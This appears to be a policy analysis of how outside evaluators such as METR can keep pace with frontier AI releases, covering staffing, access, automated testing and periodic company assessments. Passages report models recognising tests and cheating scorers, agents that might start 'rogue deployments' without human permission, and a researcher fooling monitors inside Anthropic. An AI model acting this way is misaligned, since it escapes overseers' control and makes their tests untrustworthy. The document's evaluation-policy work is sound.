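Adding testers may not even speed up the automated tests. If ten teams share a connection with a fixed request limit, each can send half as many requests as it could if five teams shared it. OpenAI raised METR's limit tenfold during the Hugging Face investigation. Without that increase, a larger team would have spent most of its time waiting for the model.

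### People, access or computing

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, thinks the main shortage is people. She told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR wanted to be many times larger and could raise the money, but couldn't find enough talent. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of the interview, reports that METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year.

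Other advertisements support her claim that money isn't the limit. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and METR says it might pay exceptional researchers much more. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post very critical of METR, gives a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks. The $71 million that donors committed to METR in 2026 would fund about 158 person-years of work at $450,000 each, if METR spent nothing on benefits or computing.

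Despite the shortage, METR can evidently find good people. In its progress report for March to June, METR reported "strong interest from candidates" and said it had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and some of its best contractors. But a new PhD graduate can't immediately lead an investigation at a frontier developer, and one of the few staff who already do the investigations would probably have to train them.

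Barnes had earlier given a different explanation in an online comment. She said METR was short of capacity, but that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger problem than METR's capacity or expertise. She suggested work that would take less of evaluators' time, such as reviewing a developer's testing plan or placing one observer inside the company. On this view, a shortage of evaluators didn't excuse developers for the lack of outside oversight.

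Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, still thinks much of the trouble with testing comes from how evaluators get access. He told Axios that companies give it voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing windows, limited connections and expensive tests.

Both diagnoses could be right at different times. When developers shared little, access was the tighter limit. Since Barnes made her comment, OpenAI has given evaluators access to selected projects, and Anthropic has let METR staff use its internal tools. Better access gives evaluators much more to examine, which takes more of their time. METR sent six people to Anthropic, about a sixth of the staff it had in August. METR now seems to be limited by staff, while less established evaluators may still lack access.

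Computing can be expensive, as METR's $400,000 bill at OpenAI showed. Axios reports that the best hacking tests now use so much computing that some are becoming too expensive to build. But a leading developer can give an evaluator credits or raise a usage limit fairly cheaply, so when an evaluator lacks the computing to test that developer's models, the reason is often that the developer hasn't granted enough access. Computing costs are a bigger problem for evaluators that want to run large tests without relying on free computing from a developer.

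Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, more staff and computing alone would produce more results without making them more reliable.

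Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists elsewhere can reach their own conclusions. This would also ease the shortage of people, because a university statistician who can't visit Anthropic could still check an evaluator's reasoning if the report contained enough data. But redactions limit what outsiders can check, and preparing evidence for publication takes evaluators' time.

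### Letting models do more of the testing

Automated red-teaming mainly saves the time people spend writing attacks, repeating them and scoring the answers. If it cut expert time from 150 to 40 hours per area, the number of employees in the calculation would fall from eight to about two. Developers already rely on it for some judgements. Anthropic used an automated assessment to conclude that Mythos 5 rarely behaved in misaligned ways, at about the same rate as Opus 4.8. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6's deployment to forecast changes in how much forbidden content the model would produce.

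Automated tests can run overnight on every new version, which suits a company that releases a model every few weeks. They are least reliable when a model can tell it is being tested or can cheat the scorer. Chan told Axios that models were doing both more often. When this happens, people have to read a sample of the transcripts, look for tricks and redesign the test.

Sharing the software would save more work, since evaluators would not each have to build the same thing. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Making test questions public is riskier than making software public, because developers may train on the questions,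 deliberately or by accident.

Automation also produces a lot to read. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages. The blogger thezvi, who had already read similar documents for three other recent Claude models, skipped over what had changed little in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is a sensible way to save time, but a reader could miss an important change in a familiar section. Developers could help by listing every test whose method or result differed from the last release.

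### Reusing earlier results

A developer can avoid repeating a test if a new model is close enough to one it has already examined. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing for each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where the extra computing might change the risk. Its *Deployment safety* page lists the document for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card.

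If 12 of the 20 releases in the calculation still got 150 expert hours per area and the other eight got a shorter check of 40 hours per area, the total would fall 29%, from 12,000 hours to 8,480. Somebody would still have to decide which models qualified for the shorter check, and a mistake could undo the benefit.

The Claude system cards show why that decision is difficult. Anthropic judged Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall and which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison is reasonable for dangers that depend on ability. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model's alignment risk was very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though it did not advance the company's capability frontier. A tester who skipped Sonnet 5 because Anthropic already had more capable models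 could have missed that increase.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so it placed the model below its "critical" threshold for hacking. METR had finished its own evaluation of Sol by the end of June. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as critical. Reusing Sol's hacking results for Astra would have seriously understated the new model's risk.

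A model may need retesting even if it hasn't changed. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that recent incidents during hacking tests made it less certain of its assessment. Any results Anthropic had carried over from before those incidents deserved the same doubt.

### Assessing the company at intervals

An evaluator can also examine a whole company periodically instead of trying to keep up with releases. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their private reasoning, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored them.

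METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' abilities, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that, from 16 February to 16 March, agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it hard to shut down.

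If METR assessed four companies twice a year, it would make eight assessments annually. Testing ten releases from each company would take 40 assessments, although each could be much smaller. With regular assessments, a company can't use a launch date to cut the work short, and METR can study models that never reach the public. METR considers this approach "much more promising" for misalignment than judging one model at its release.

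Some of the work also stays useful when the model changes. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. That finding applies to any model the same monitors watch. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system in three weeks. If both worked full-time, that took about 240 hours, fewer than the 600 hours calculated for one release across four risk areas.

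The main drawback is the time between assessments. METR published its findings on 19 May, two months after the period they covered. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. METR expected that rogue deployments could become much harder to stop within months. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026, more than half a year after the first.

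A company assessment doesn't replace every test at release either. Whether the public version of a model will help someone grow a virus depends on that version's safeguards, which someone has to check before release.

The first round also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it publicly. Partly to protect its relationships with the companies, METR avoided some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that weren't central to its assessment. The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements.

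### Testing earlier and releasing later

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Starting earlier also gives testers more time to learn how a model behaves, so they could spread the work of the last week before release over months.

Testing models during training wouldn't reduce the total work and might increase it. A model changes throughout training, so a danger that testers find in March may have disappeared by May, and a new one may have appeared. Testers would need to repeat important tests on later versions, and the developer's engineers would have to prepare those versions and explain what had changed. Automated tests could detect sudden changes so that experts know when to look more closely.

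Slower releases leave more time for testing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests after realising the model might reach the critical threshold. OpenAI then gave a limited set of organisations access before its paying customers, and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. By late September, according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were slowing some training to improve safety.

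Anthropic went further in November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

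In the calculation, halving the number of releases would halve the hours needed if each new model took no longer to test. Each may take longer, though, because a model released after a longer gap will probably have changed more. The 14-day wait would be long enough for UK AISI's automated tests but not for its full expert red-teaming. The pause on releases could last longer, but outside testers will benefit only if Anthropic lets them use the unreleased models.
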